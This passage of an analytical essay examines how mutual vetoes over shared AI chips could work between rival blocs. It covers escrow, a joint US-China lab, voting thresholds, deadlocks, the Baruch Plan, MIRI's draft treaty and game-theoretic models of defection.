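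A single copy of a model can't give A a full veto over its use and also fully protect B from being cut off. If B wants to use the copy and A objects, either the copy runs and A has no veto over that use, or it doesn't run and A has cut B off. Better cryptography can't remove this conflict, because the two guarantees contradict each other.

The blocs could still apply each promise to different uses. They might give each other irrevocable access to last year's model and keep a veto over this year's. They might issue licences that nobody can cancel for twelve months but both must renew afterwards. Or they might use baseline rules, which set the limited uses a chip still allows after its licence expires, to guarantee that a model both have approved as safe can still run. Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable approval is risky because people may discover a model's dangers only long after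 its release.

Every such guarantee also weakens the veto as a threat. If B can keep last year's model for good, A can take away only the improvements in this year's model. Those may be slight for routine office work but could matter a great deal in cyber defence.

### Enforced sharing and escrow

B may also want a guarantee that A will share future models. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which A's chips would not deploy a new model until they had verified that A had shared it with B. They think this rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party acting like an escrow provider, which holds something valuable for two parties and releases it on agreed terms.

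If A's chips waited to deploy a model until B confirmed receiving it, B could delay the deployment by staying silent. If they waited only until they had sent the file, A could cut the cable to B and deploy the model anyway. FlexHEG chips could record what they had sent and to which devices, but not whether it had arrived. An escrow holder could confirm receipt, check that the file was the model A meant to deploy, and keep it available for B.

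But the holder would then have a complete copy, which a thief could steal or the holder's host state could seize. The blocs could limit this risk by giving the holder only the key and storing the encrypted file elsewhere. They would still have to decide whether the holder could release the model against A's wishes. That power would remove A's veto, but without it B would have no guarantee. Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would expect each other to share and would enforce this by means other than the chips. The recipient might even pay a market price.

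### A joint US-China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose preventing a race through equal access rather than a veto. They argue that disarmament would give up too much, because the models with military uses would also cure diseases and create wealth, while sharing a model costs almost nothing. If the leader always shared its best model, the other country could catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive military advantage.

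A promise to share isn't credible, because either country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading laboratory from each country and giving the new one the best researchers and the largest stock of compute in the world. As long as the merged laboratory stayed at the frontier, each country would know that it had access to the best model.

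The laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the compute for running these models about equally. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less compute could run 10,000 times fewer copies. Their article does not include a veto or a rule for leaving.

The credibility argument works only if no secret laboratory is better than the joint one. The joint laboratory's money and talent make this more likely but do not guarantee it, and a government could use the joint laboratory's discoveries in its own project. Aarne and Petrie suggest using flexHEGs to verify that nobody is doing frontier development outside a shared project, a check that Goldstein and Salib's plan lacks.

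The effect of one country leaving depends on when it leaves and where the chips are. Suppose A and B found such a laboratory and divide the million shared chips equally, with each half on its owner's territory. If A leaves after both have received the latest model, A has 700,000 chips and B has 600,000. Because the model is easy to copy, a veto over it would be ineffective, and B can't punish A by taking it back. But B has its own copy, so it hasn't been left behind either. Both lose the joint research, so A has reason to leave only if it expects to advance faster alone.

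Now suppose the laboratory and all the shared chips are on A's territory. When a new model finishes training, A locks B's staff out before B receives a copy. A then has the new model and 1,200,000 chips, while B has the previous model and 100,000. An agreement to divide the chips equally does not help B if A can seize B's half. Goldstein and Salib wanted to prevent one country from keeping a better model to itself, but here the laboratory makes that possible.

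A temporary veto could protect B during that interval. The blocs could train each new model on protected hardware, store it under a split key, and decrypt it only when both were ready to receive it. Each would then get irrevocable access on chips in its own territory. If A seized the laboratory before decryption, it would get only an encrypted file, provided that the hardware protections held. A could still leave after the next release, and its researchers would take home whatever they had learned. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between rival researchers because leaks help both countries keep up, but they would also make it easier for either country to continue alone.

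## Who must sign, and what happens when someone refuses

With two blocs, both must sign, so each can stop the other. If more parties join, they have to decide which of them are approvers and how many signatures are enough. They also have to decide what the chips do while the approvers argue, and that choice can matter more than the vote.

### Unanimity and majorities

Where a request needs k of n votes, a bloc with v votes can block it alone only if the others hold fewer than k, so n − v must be less than k. Because votes are whole numbers, this means

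v ≥ n − k + 1.

If A, B and a third bloc, C, have one vote each and two votes are enough to pass a request, a bloc needs 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 votes to block alone. None has two, so when A refuses, B and C can pass the request without it. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at n − k votes (total votes minus votes required), which is one too few. Their formula would give A a veto with its single vote, and under unanimity it would give a veto to a state with no votes. The error doesn't undermine their argument, but a negotiator who relied on the formula could accept too few votes for a veto.

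States could also have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. But the voting threshold limits how many members can hold a veto. If a decision needs 67 of 100 votes, a member needs 34 to block it alone, so at most two members can have a veto. Three vetoes require a threshold of at least 68, and five require at least 81. At 81, each of the five would need 20 votes, which leaves none for anyone else, so every decision would need the agreement of all voting members.

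Aarne and Petrie therefore focus on the simpler arrangement, in which a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every rule change. Smaller states might see little reason to join on those terms, so they could share one signature as a bloc. The bloc would then have a veto, but its individual members would not unless the bloc also decided by unanimity.

Under unanimity, a coalition cannot impose rules on an approver that objects, for example by forcing the leading developer to share its technology. A majority could do so, and some would see that as an advantage, because a majority could also restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept majority rule if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. The United States and China probably know their own positions too well for this to appeal to them.

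### The cost of each extra veto

Every additional approver is another party that can refuse a request for a bad reason. As an illustration, suppose each approver independently refuses a sound request 10 per cent of the time, whether through error, delay or a wish to bargain. If all must sign, the share of sound requests that pass is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 per cent with two approvers and 35 per cent with ten. Suppose also that each approver recognises and refuses a dangerous request half the time. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare signing rules:

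| Signatures needed | Sound requests that pass | Dangerous requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 19% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% |

Requiring eight signatures out of ten gives better results in both columns than requiring two out of two. But under that rule no approver with one vote can block anything alone, so it isn't a mutual veto. The calculation also assumes that approvers decide independently. If the ten belonged to two alliances and followed their leaders, they would behave much more like two approvers.

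More vetoes don't always make an arrangement more cautious. Refusing to approve a training run leaves the chips idle, but refusing to approve a new safety rule leaves developers free to do whatever the old rules allowed. Aarne and Petrie point out that a new restriction can pass only if the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it, and a larger group is likely to include a more tolerant one. A larger group would also take longer to agree, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months.

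An approver may also refuse a sound request because it wants to be paid. Economists call a resource an anticommons when several owners can each exclude users from it. The legal scholar Michael Heller introduced the idea to explain why many buildings in Moscow stood empty after 1990 while kiosks filled the streets. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agents, any of whom could refuse.

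Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned this into a mathematical model. In their example, two people control a car park beside a village. One sells green permits and the other sells red permits, and a driver needs both. If Q cars use the car park, a driver will pay at most a − bQ in total. Suppose a is $12 and b is 10 cents, so 120 cars would come if parking were free. When the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the number of cars is

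Q = (12 − p₁ − p₂) / 0.1.

The first seller earns p₁Q, which is highest when 12 − 2p₁ − p₂ = 0. The second seller's condition is the same with the prices swapped, so both charge $4. Drivers pay $8 for both permits, 40 cars come, and the sellers earn $320 between them. A single owner would charge $6 for both, attract 60 cars and earn $360. The two sellers earn less because each ignores how its price reduces the other's sales. A driver put off by the price of a green permit doesn't buy a red one either.

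With n sellers, each charges a/(n + 1), and 1/(n + 1) as many cars come as would if parking were free. Total income is n(a²/b)/(n + 1)². With five sellers, the car park in the example would attract 20 cars and earn $200. With eleven, it would attract 10 cars and earn $110.

The model applies only loosely to shared compute. Buchanan and Yoon assume that the sellers cannot make a deal with each other, but two blocs could easily trade approvals, with A signing for B's run if B signs for A's. A university or small state that needed ten signatures and had none to offer in return would be in a position more like the driver's. The car park also gets congested, so each extra car makes parking less valuable for everyone else, which is why a single owner admits the right number of cars. If chips were not congested, a single owner might leave some idle to keep the price up.

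Buchanan and Yoon also acknowledge that people who issue permits may not want money, and that a zealot may refuse any offer. An approver that believes a training run could end in catastrophe would be hard to buy off and would see some of the idle capacity as the purpose of the arrangement.

### When the approvers cannot agree on new rules

Suppose the rules at the shared site allow training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁷ operations and expire on 31 December. In November, B proposes to halve the limit, which would rule out A's planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. A refuses to sign. What happens on 1 January depends on how the blocs designed the system.

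Each version of the rules needs some kind of expiry, because otherwise A could agree to a stricter rule and never install it. Even if chips reported which version they were running, and anyone who fell behind faced the threat of retaliation, A could delay its installation until B had finished, and for a while only A would be able to break the new limit. An expiry date prevents this. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct faults quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed constant revision.

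If both blocs must sign any renewal, the site locks on 1 January. The bloc that can better endure a shutdown then has more bargaining power. A has more chips outside the site, so B might have to accept the old limit. Aarne and Petrie describe an even worse case, in which A has secretly found a way past the lock. A could then refuse every renewal and keep using its own chips after B's stop.

Aarne and Petrie's basic design lets some of the approvers extend the current rules, to avoid a general shutdown. If one signature is enough, A can extend the old limit by itself and B gains nothing by refusing, so the bloc that prefers the existing rules has the leverage. Aarne and Petrie also suggest requiring a majority, but with only two blocs a majority means both, so either could still lock the site. With three blocs, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

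If an extension needs few signatures, it also becomes easier to cheat. A could sign B's stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for a data centre that B doesn't know about. The chips there would have no way of finding out that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but makes hold-ups easier. If m of n approvers must sign an extension, m of them can extend the old rules in secret, and n − m + 1 can block an extension that everyone else wants. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five approvers, the choices are:

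| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to extend secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A technical fix could loosen this trade-off. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each approver's secret key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. If this worked, the blocs could require few signatures for an extension without encouraging secret ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. In the meantime, chips could use remote attestation to prove which version they had loaded, and block any return to an older one. That would expose most cheating, although A might claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit when it had moved them to a secret site.

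Baseline rules would make a deadlock less damaging. On 1 January, A's large training run would stop, but its hospitals could keep using existing models. Aarne and Petrie compare baseline rules to a bill of rights, because no later rule could forbid computing below a certain scale. Such rules could make a separate extension procedure unnecessary. They would also make majority voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could decline the new rules and keep the baseline. But the bloc that least needed frontier research would then have the leverage, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would tolerate being shut out of that research indefinitely. They also expect baseline rules to be very difficult to build into early flexHEGs.

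The blocs could instead agree that rules may only become looser. Nobody would then have to fear a later update that made the chips report to a foreign government. The simplest way to do this is to make updates optional, so that owners install a new version only if it gives them more freedom. B's proposal would fail at once, and A's old limit would stand. A bloc content with the current rules has the leverage here too, because the other bloc has to offer something to get them changed.

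That arrangement could suit a cautious bloc if the starting rules were strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI accident after which governments ban all large computing jobs on the new chips, then allow particular kinds as evidence of their safety accumulates. A would have to persuade B to permit each new kind of training. However, owners who didn't have to update could keep a version with a security flaw, and better algorithms might make jobs below the original limit dangerous. If the rules could never become stricter, neither problem could be fixed.

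A broader safeguard would be to write limits on future rules into the first version. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard, because a chip cannot easily check whether a proposed rule disadvantages a particular country.

### Letting one approver halt frontier research

All these devices are meant to break deadlocks. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver stop the whole industry. They think requiring every major party's consent before frontier AI goes further could be justified, because the technology could affect everyone and might threaten human survival. The idea works best if the blocs can separate chips used for research from chips that run finished models. The veto would apply to the research chips, while baseline rules would keep the others working and prevent anyone from using them for research.

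An obvious objection is that a party with a veto will demand something in return for its signature. Suppose A expects its next model to be worth $50 billion and B has no large training run planned. B could ask for a copy of the model, or for something unrelated such as lower tariffs, and A would be better off agreeing to any demand that cost it less than $50 billion. If B also had a run waiting, A could block it in return, and the blocs would probably approve each other's runs. The party that has fallen behind therefore has the most to gain from refusing. A might not believe B's threat to refuse, but B has little to lose by making it.

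Some of this pressure may be desirable. Aarne and Petrie mention that approvers could use it to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or higher safety standards. But B can describe a demand for lower tariffs as a safety concern, and A can dismiss a real concern as blackmail. The blocs could require B to give reasons, as many permit offices must when they refuse an application, but somebody would have to decide whether the reasons were good enough, and B would no longer have a veto if that person could overrule it.

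Limiting the veto to research chips would not remove the problem, because the veto would still cover the frontier runs, which A values most. Whether one approver should be able to halt those runs depends on how dangerous they are. If a single run could cause a catastrophe, some extortion may be worth tolerating for the power to stop it, but if the danger is modest, the veto mainly burdens whoever is ahead.

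### Vetoes that restrain and vetoes that shield

A mutual veto restrains a defector when both blocs must sign for the chips to keep running, but shields it when both must sign before it can be punished. Suppose B discovers that A has misdescribed a training run. If the run needs a fresh licence from B each week, B can end it by refusing to sign, even if A objects. If the licences continue until both blocs have found A in breach, A can vote against the finding and keep training.

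The United Nations argued over the second kind of veto in 1946. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a violator only if all five great powers agreed, and one of them might be the violator. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said in the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

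Baruch added the demand himself. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the American report on which he based his plan had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". According to TIME's *Atomic Diplomacy*, US Secretary of State James Byrnes also disagreed with Baruch about how much to emphasise it.

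In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* dealt with two vetoes in separate clauses. The first clause barred governments from using a veto to obstruct the control agency's work or inspections. The second, in the draft sent to the full commission, barred wilful violators from using one to escape punishment. The drafting committee had failed to agree on either clause, but the report passed ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

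That vote helps explain the Soviet position. A country that could expect ten of the twelve members to oppose it had reason to fear being found guilty whatever it did. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an analysis from the period, describes the veto as a reassurance to the Soviets against a usually hostile Security Council majority. It also notes that within five days of Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, was ready to discuss the veto clause but not the substance of the plan.

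The veto may not have decided the outcome. A 1972 study for the US Congress lists it as one of three main disputes, along with whether the authority should own atomic plants or only inspect them, and the stages by which the United States would hand over its information and facilities. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the commission's reports.

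A mutual veto over shared chips avoids part of the 1946 dispute, because B can punish A by refusing to sign, without asking a council. A holds the same power over B, so neither depends on the goodwill of a majority. This works only when the penalty is stopping the shared chips. Fining A or confiscating its outside chips would require a collective decision, and if the rules required A's consent, A could again block its own punishment. B can also refuse to sign when A has done nothing wrong, and A gets no hearing before its chips stop. A therefore has reason to fear an unfair refusal, much as the Soviet Union feared an unfair verdict, although A can refuse to sign in return.

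### The Executive Council in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that contains both kinds of veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could take proactive decisions only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and any council member could veto that body's decisions.

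| Decision | If the United States or China refuses | Effect on a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The run does not start | Restrains |
| Exempt a larger run that the technical body considers safe | The exemption fails | Restrains |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | The member can veto the order | Can shield |
| Approve a challenge inspection of a suspected site | The council does not approve it | Can shield |
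| Keep an emergency limit for more than 30 days | The limit lapses | Can shield |

Approval of training runs is a clear case of joint permission, because American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the training site and both would have to approve the run in writing before it began. Either could refuse or demand changes. The draft bans larger runs outright, apart from the exemptions. Every other country would face a one-sided veto, because the two inspectors could refuse a French run but France would have no say over an American or Chinese one.

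The protection is weaker once a run is under way. The technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour, but the draft's article on the council makes no exception for a member whose own run is at issue. On that wording, China and the United States could each veto a pause in their own runs. Each could also withhold consent for a challenge inspection on its territory. A member that disliked the technical body's findings could refuse to approve the body's budget.

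The head of the technical body could lower a training limit at once if delay would create a security risk, but this emergency limit would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, a country that wanted to train at the old level could vote no and wait for the change to lapse. A deadlock would therefore let the work resume, though a run of that size would still need both inspectors' approval. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a deadlock stops the work because the permission expires instead of the restriction.

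Enforcement could continue even after a blocked vote. Under the draft, the United States and China would verify and enforce the agreement in parallel, using their own intelligence services. The draft also provides for sanctions and, if necessary, the disruption of a dangerous project. Those measures would work even if the accused objected, but the two governments would then act against each other outside the council, which is riskier than withholding a signature.

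The drafters could remove most of the protection a veto gives a defector by changing what happens when the members disagree. A pause could last until both agreed to lift it, an emergency limit could stay in force until both agreed to relax it, and a challenge inspection could go ahead unless both objected. With only two members, the inspection rule would let each order an inspection of the other whenever it liked. China and the United States might then accuse each other of using inspections to steal secrets.

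## Whether a mutual veto would deter defection

A veto deters A only if A expects to do worse by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Aarne and Petrie make this comparison in a small mathematical model of two rival states or blocs. The model covers agreements based on flexHEG chips in general and does not include a veto, but it shows which quantities a veto would have to change.

### The payoff model

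Each bloc can keep the agreement or secretly defect. Once the other bloc finds out, the two race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value a bloc places on cooperation, in which both keep the agreement and the present balance of power lasts. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, the bloc values winning twice as highly as cooperation.
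- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a bloc wins the race if it was the first to defect. It is about 0.5 if the other bloc detects the breach at once, and rises with the length of the defector's head start.

A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race. Defection therefore pays off only if there is no catastrophe and the defector wins, which makes its expected value

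U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

Cooperation holds as long as defecting is worth less than 1. Suppose A values winning at 1.5 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1. Defecting is worth 1.35 times A's chance of winning, so A gains from it only if that chance is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If A values winning at 2, the threshold falls to 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

The value of winning also affects how A should respond to what it expects B to do. This table shows A's payoffs if P(doom) is 0.1 and the first defector has a 0.6 chance of winning:

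| What happens | A's payoff if U(W) = 1.5 | A's payoff if U(W) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| A defects first | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Both race from the start | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| B defects first | 0.54 | 0.72 |

If U(W) is 2, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by racing, whatever B does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes this view to people who want their country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In its illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view, partly because they think its supporters underestimate the dangers of a race.

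If U(W) is 1.5, A does best by keeping the agreement when it expects B to keep it, and by racing when it expects B to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. To deter A, a veto has to lower P(W|D) enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it doesn't have to make winning worthless. In a stag hunt, each bloc still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

### How much states want to win

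Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. They reason that a state valuing territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because the respondents had allowed for possible international cooperation and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war caused by competition over AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also models the choice between racing and pausing, uses 15 per cent.

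For cooperation to hold, the defector's chance of winning has to stay below these limits:

| P(doom) | U(W) = 1.5 | U(W) = 2 | U(W) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.56 |

If the limit is below 0.5, defection is worthwhile even when B detects a breach immediately and starts racing the same day, because A still has about an even chance of winning. With P(doom) at 0.1, the limit falls below 0.5 once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. A state with a U(W) of 10 would be tempted to defect for an even chance of winning unless it believed that a race carried more than an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Better monitoring can't deter such a state, and a veto could do so only by leaving the defector worse placed than its rival.

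These values depend on what governments believe, and some American statements suggest a high U(W). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a project like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the two countries have different limits, and the agreement's stability depends on the one more tempted to defect.

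Winning may also be worth less than its advocates expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. A government that accepted this argument would assign a lower U(W), and the same veto would deter it more easily.

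### When the chance of winning stops mattering

If a race is dangerous enough, even a bloc that was certain to win would not start one. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but this formula is wrong. A bloc that is certain to win expects U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than 1 only if

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Suppose U(W) is 3, P(doom) is 0.4 and cooperating is worth 1. A defector certain to win would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and one with a 0.7 chance of winning would expect 1.26, so both would do better by defecting. Aarne and Petrie's formula implies instead that nobody would defect, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. With these values, cooperation holds only if the defector's chance of winning is below 0.56. P(doom) would have to exceed 0.67 to deter a defector who was certain to win.

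The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. Above 2, the published formula makes cooperation look safer than it is. Below 2, it is too strict. When U(W) is 1.5, for example, it requires a P(doom) of 0.67, but 0.33 is enough. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 limit, which Aarne and Petrie derived from the correct inequality.

Even the corrected threshold is probably too reassuring, because a bloc with a long lead could use some of it to make its AI safer. Suppose U(W) is 3, P(doom) is 0.7 and A is certain to win. Defecting is worth 0.9, so A keeps the agreement. If A could slow down and take precautions that cut P(doom) to 0.4, and still had a 0.8 chance of winning, defecting would be worth 1.44. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem and conclude that their model overestimates the stability of very weak agreements.

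### Whether losing is as bad as catastrophe

The model gives defeat and catastrophe the same value, although most governments would presumably rather lose a race than see their country destroyed. If losing is worth L instead of 0, cooperation requires

P(W|D) < [1/(1 − P(doom)) − L] / [U(W) − L].

Suppose P(doom) is 0.1 and defeat is half as good as the present balance of power, so L is 0.5. With U(W) at 1.5, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.61. With U(W) at 2, it falls from 0.56 to 0.41, and no detection would be fast enough to deter A. Even an L of 0.25 would bring the limit at U(W) = 2 just below 0.5. Aarne and Petrie say a more realistic value for defeat could make defection "somewhat more tempting". That seems too mild for a bloc that values winning this highly.

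However, a model can also separate defeat from catastrophe by making catastrophe worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players racing to deploy AGI, assigns catastrophe its own cost and subtracts it from the winner's expected gain. If catastrophe is worth −4 in Aarne and Petrie's model and defeat stays at 0, A's expected payoff from defecting falls by 0.4 when U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.1. The limit then rises from 0.56 to 0.78.

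The two adjustments have opposite effects because they differ in how much worse they make catastrophe than the present. With L at 0.5, A would gain as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe. With catastrophe at −4, it would lose five times as much as it could gain. To predict A's behaviour, a negotiator therefore needs to know how A's leaders weigh the loss from catastrophe against the gain from victory, as well as whether they would prefer defeat to catastrophe.

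Fear of defeat can also drive a race that neither side wants. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes two such situations. In a trust game, both sides prefer to pause together, but each worries about being the only one to do so. In preemption, both sides race even though they may expect the race to end in ruin, because they fear the other side's first move more. A reliable veto could ease this fear. If B can stop a secret run by A, B has less reason to start its own as a precaution.

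### What a veto changes in the model

A veto deters defection mainly by lowering P(W|D), the probability that a defector wins. If B has no veto and discovers A's forbidden run on day 40, it can protest and start racing, but A still has its chips and a 40-day head start. A veto would also let B stop A's work on the shared chips. A would then expect a lower chance of winning, unless it had enough outside compute to continue or doubted that B would refuse to sign.

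The veto may fail to deter A if A has secretly broken the lock and B has not. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 under an agreement with inspections but no locks, 0.5 under a veto that works, and 0.95 if only A has broken the lock. If the lock fails in this way with probability s, A's average chance of winning under the veto is 0.5 + 0.45s. The veto therefore deters A better than inspections as long as s is below about 22 per cent. With P(doom) at 0.1 and U(W) at 2, cooperation requires s to stay below about 12 per cent, but with U(W) at 1.5, even 50 per cent would be low enough.

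Unfortunately, A's engineers can attack a few of its own chips in a laboratory and tell their government to defect only if they succeed, so A does not have to decide based on an average. If they succeed, A's chance of winning is 0.95, and defecting is worth 1.28 at U(W) = 1.5 and 1.71 at U(W) = 2. If they fail, A keeps the agreement, and B may never learn that they tried. A therefore has good reason to look for a flaw even if it will probably not find one, and a flaw becomes more valuable the more B depends on A's signature.

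The kind of flaw also matters. If A's engineers have to break open each chip by hand, they will free only a few at a time, and B may notice before A has built much of a lead. A flaw in the software or firmware could free hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think such a flaw is difficult to rule out, and that this could make some states refuse to sign an agreement with enforced rules.

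### Verification or enforcement

Suppose A breaches an agreement that relies on verification alone, and B discovers the breach on day 40. B's chips aren't locked, so it can start a large run of its own on day 41. A knows this and can't expect much of a lead, so its chance of winning if it defects, P(W|D), stays close to 0.5. If locks enforced the agreement, B would first have to unlock its own chips, and it may not have spent years studying how to do so. This is why Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification alone to be more stable in most cases.

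The same freedom makes the collapse of a verification agreement more dangerous, because both blocs would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for methods the agreement had prohibited. In the model, this added danger can make the agreement more stable by lowering the value of defection. With U(W) at 2 and P(W|D) at 0.6, defection is worth 1.08 if P(doom) is 0.1 but only 0.96 if it is 0.2. If A defects anyway, however, through misjudgement or because it values winning more than B thought, the chance of catastrophe is twice as high.

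Enforcement is better when a breach can do irreparable harm before anyone has time to respond. If A could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, B's freedom to start racing the next day would be worth nothing. A might even risk a catastrophe to gain that advantage. Aarne and Petrie do not find this scenario particularly plausible at present, provided verification works almost in real time. If inspectors needed weeks to recognise a forbidden run, the lock would become useful much sooner, because even a breach that took weeks to do harm could succeed before anyone responded.

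Enforced rules also make it harder to leave an agreement suddenly. A state can leave a verification agreement and use all its chips the same day. If its chips carry locks it can't break, it has to make new ones without them, and the other parties can see this in advance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could spread chip production across several countries, so that no bloc could make chips without locks alone.

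A limited veto could be added to verification without locking every chip. If A claimed that 5,000 chips had gone missing in transit, the blocs could refuse to renew those chips' operating licences, so B would not have to trust A's claim. This would work only if the licence needed B's signature. Aarne and Petrie also describe a version in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough. That stops a rival from shutting off a state's chips, but it gives B no veto, because A can license its own chips.

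A veto also gives B a way to respond to small breaches. In Aarne and Petrie's model, any detected violation destroys the agreement, but a bloc might refuse one inspection or deploy one model without the required tests, and its rival would hardly want to start a race over that. B could instead withhold its signature for A's next run until A admitted extra inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest temporary, more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust, though they point out that finding one secret data centre makes people wonder how many others exist.

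### How long there is to respond

The time available for a response may shrink even if both blocs keep the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Before the pause, the follower gets about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it catches up there is less to copy, so it would need 12 months to draw level with a leader that had stopped. If the follower secretly resumed development, the leader would have those 12 months to discover the breach and respond.

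Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After two years, each country has 16 times as much, and the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. The leader then has to monitor more closely to find a breach in time. Gan calculates that once the response window falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. In his main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

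Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also made verified commitments to safety research during the pause, cooperation could last 25.5 months. Gan compares these figures with Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. All three periods are well short of that five-year pause. The payoffs and starting conditions are assumptions, so the results show how a pause could weaken over time but do not predict when it would end.

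Defection is harder to deter when rivals are more evenly matched. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is worrying for A and B, which are close to evenly matched, normally working with 700,000 and 600,000 chips.

The countries Gan describes can respond to a breach only by resuming development. A veto would also let them stop the cheater. If all new chips carried the locks, the response window could shrink more slowly, because a secret project would have to rely on chips outside the veto, and the supply of those might grow more slowly. The blocs would still need to find the project, and any chip with a broken lock would add to the supply outside the veto.

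### The veto compared with MAIM

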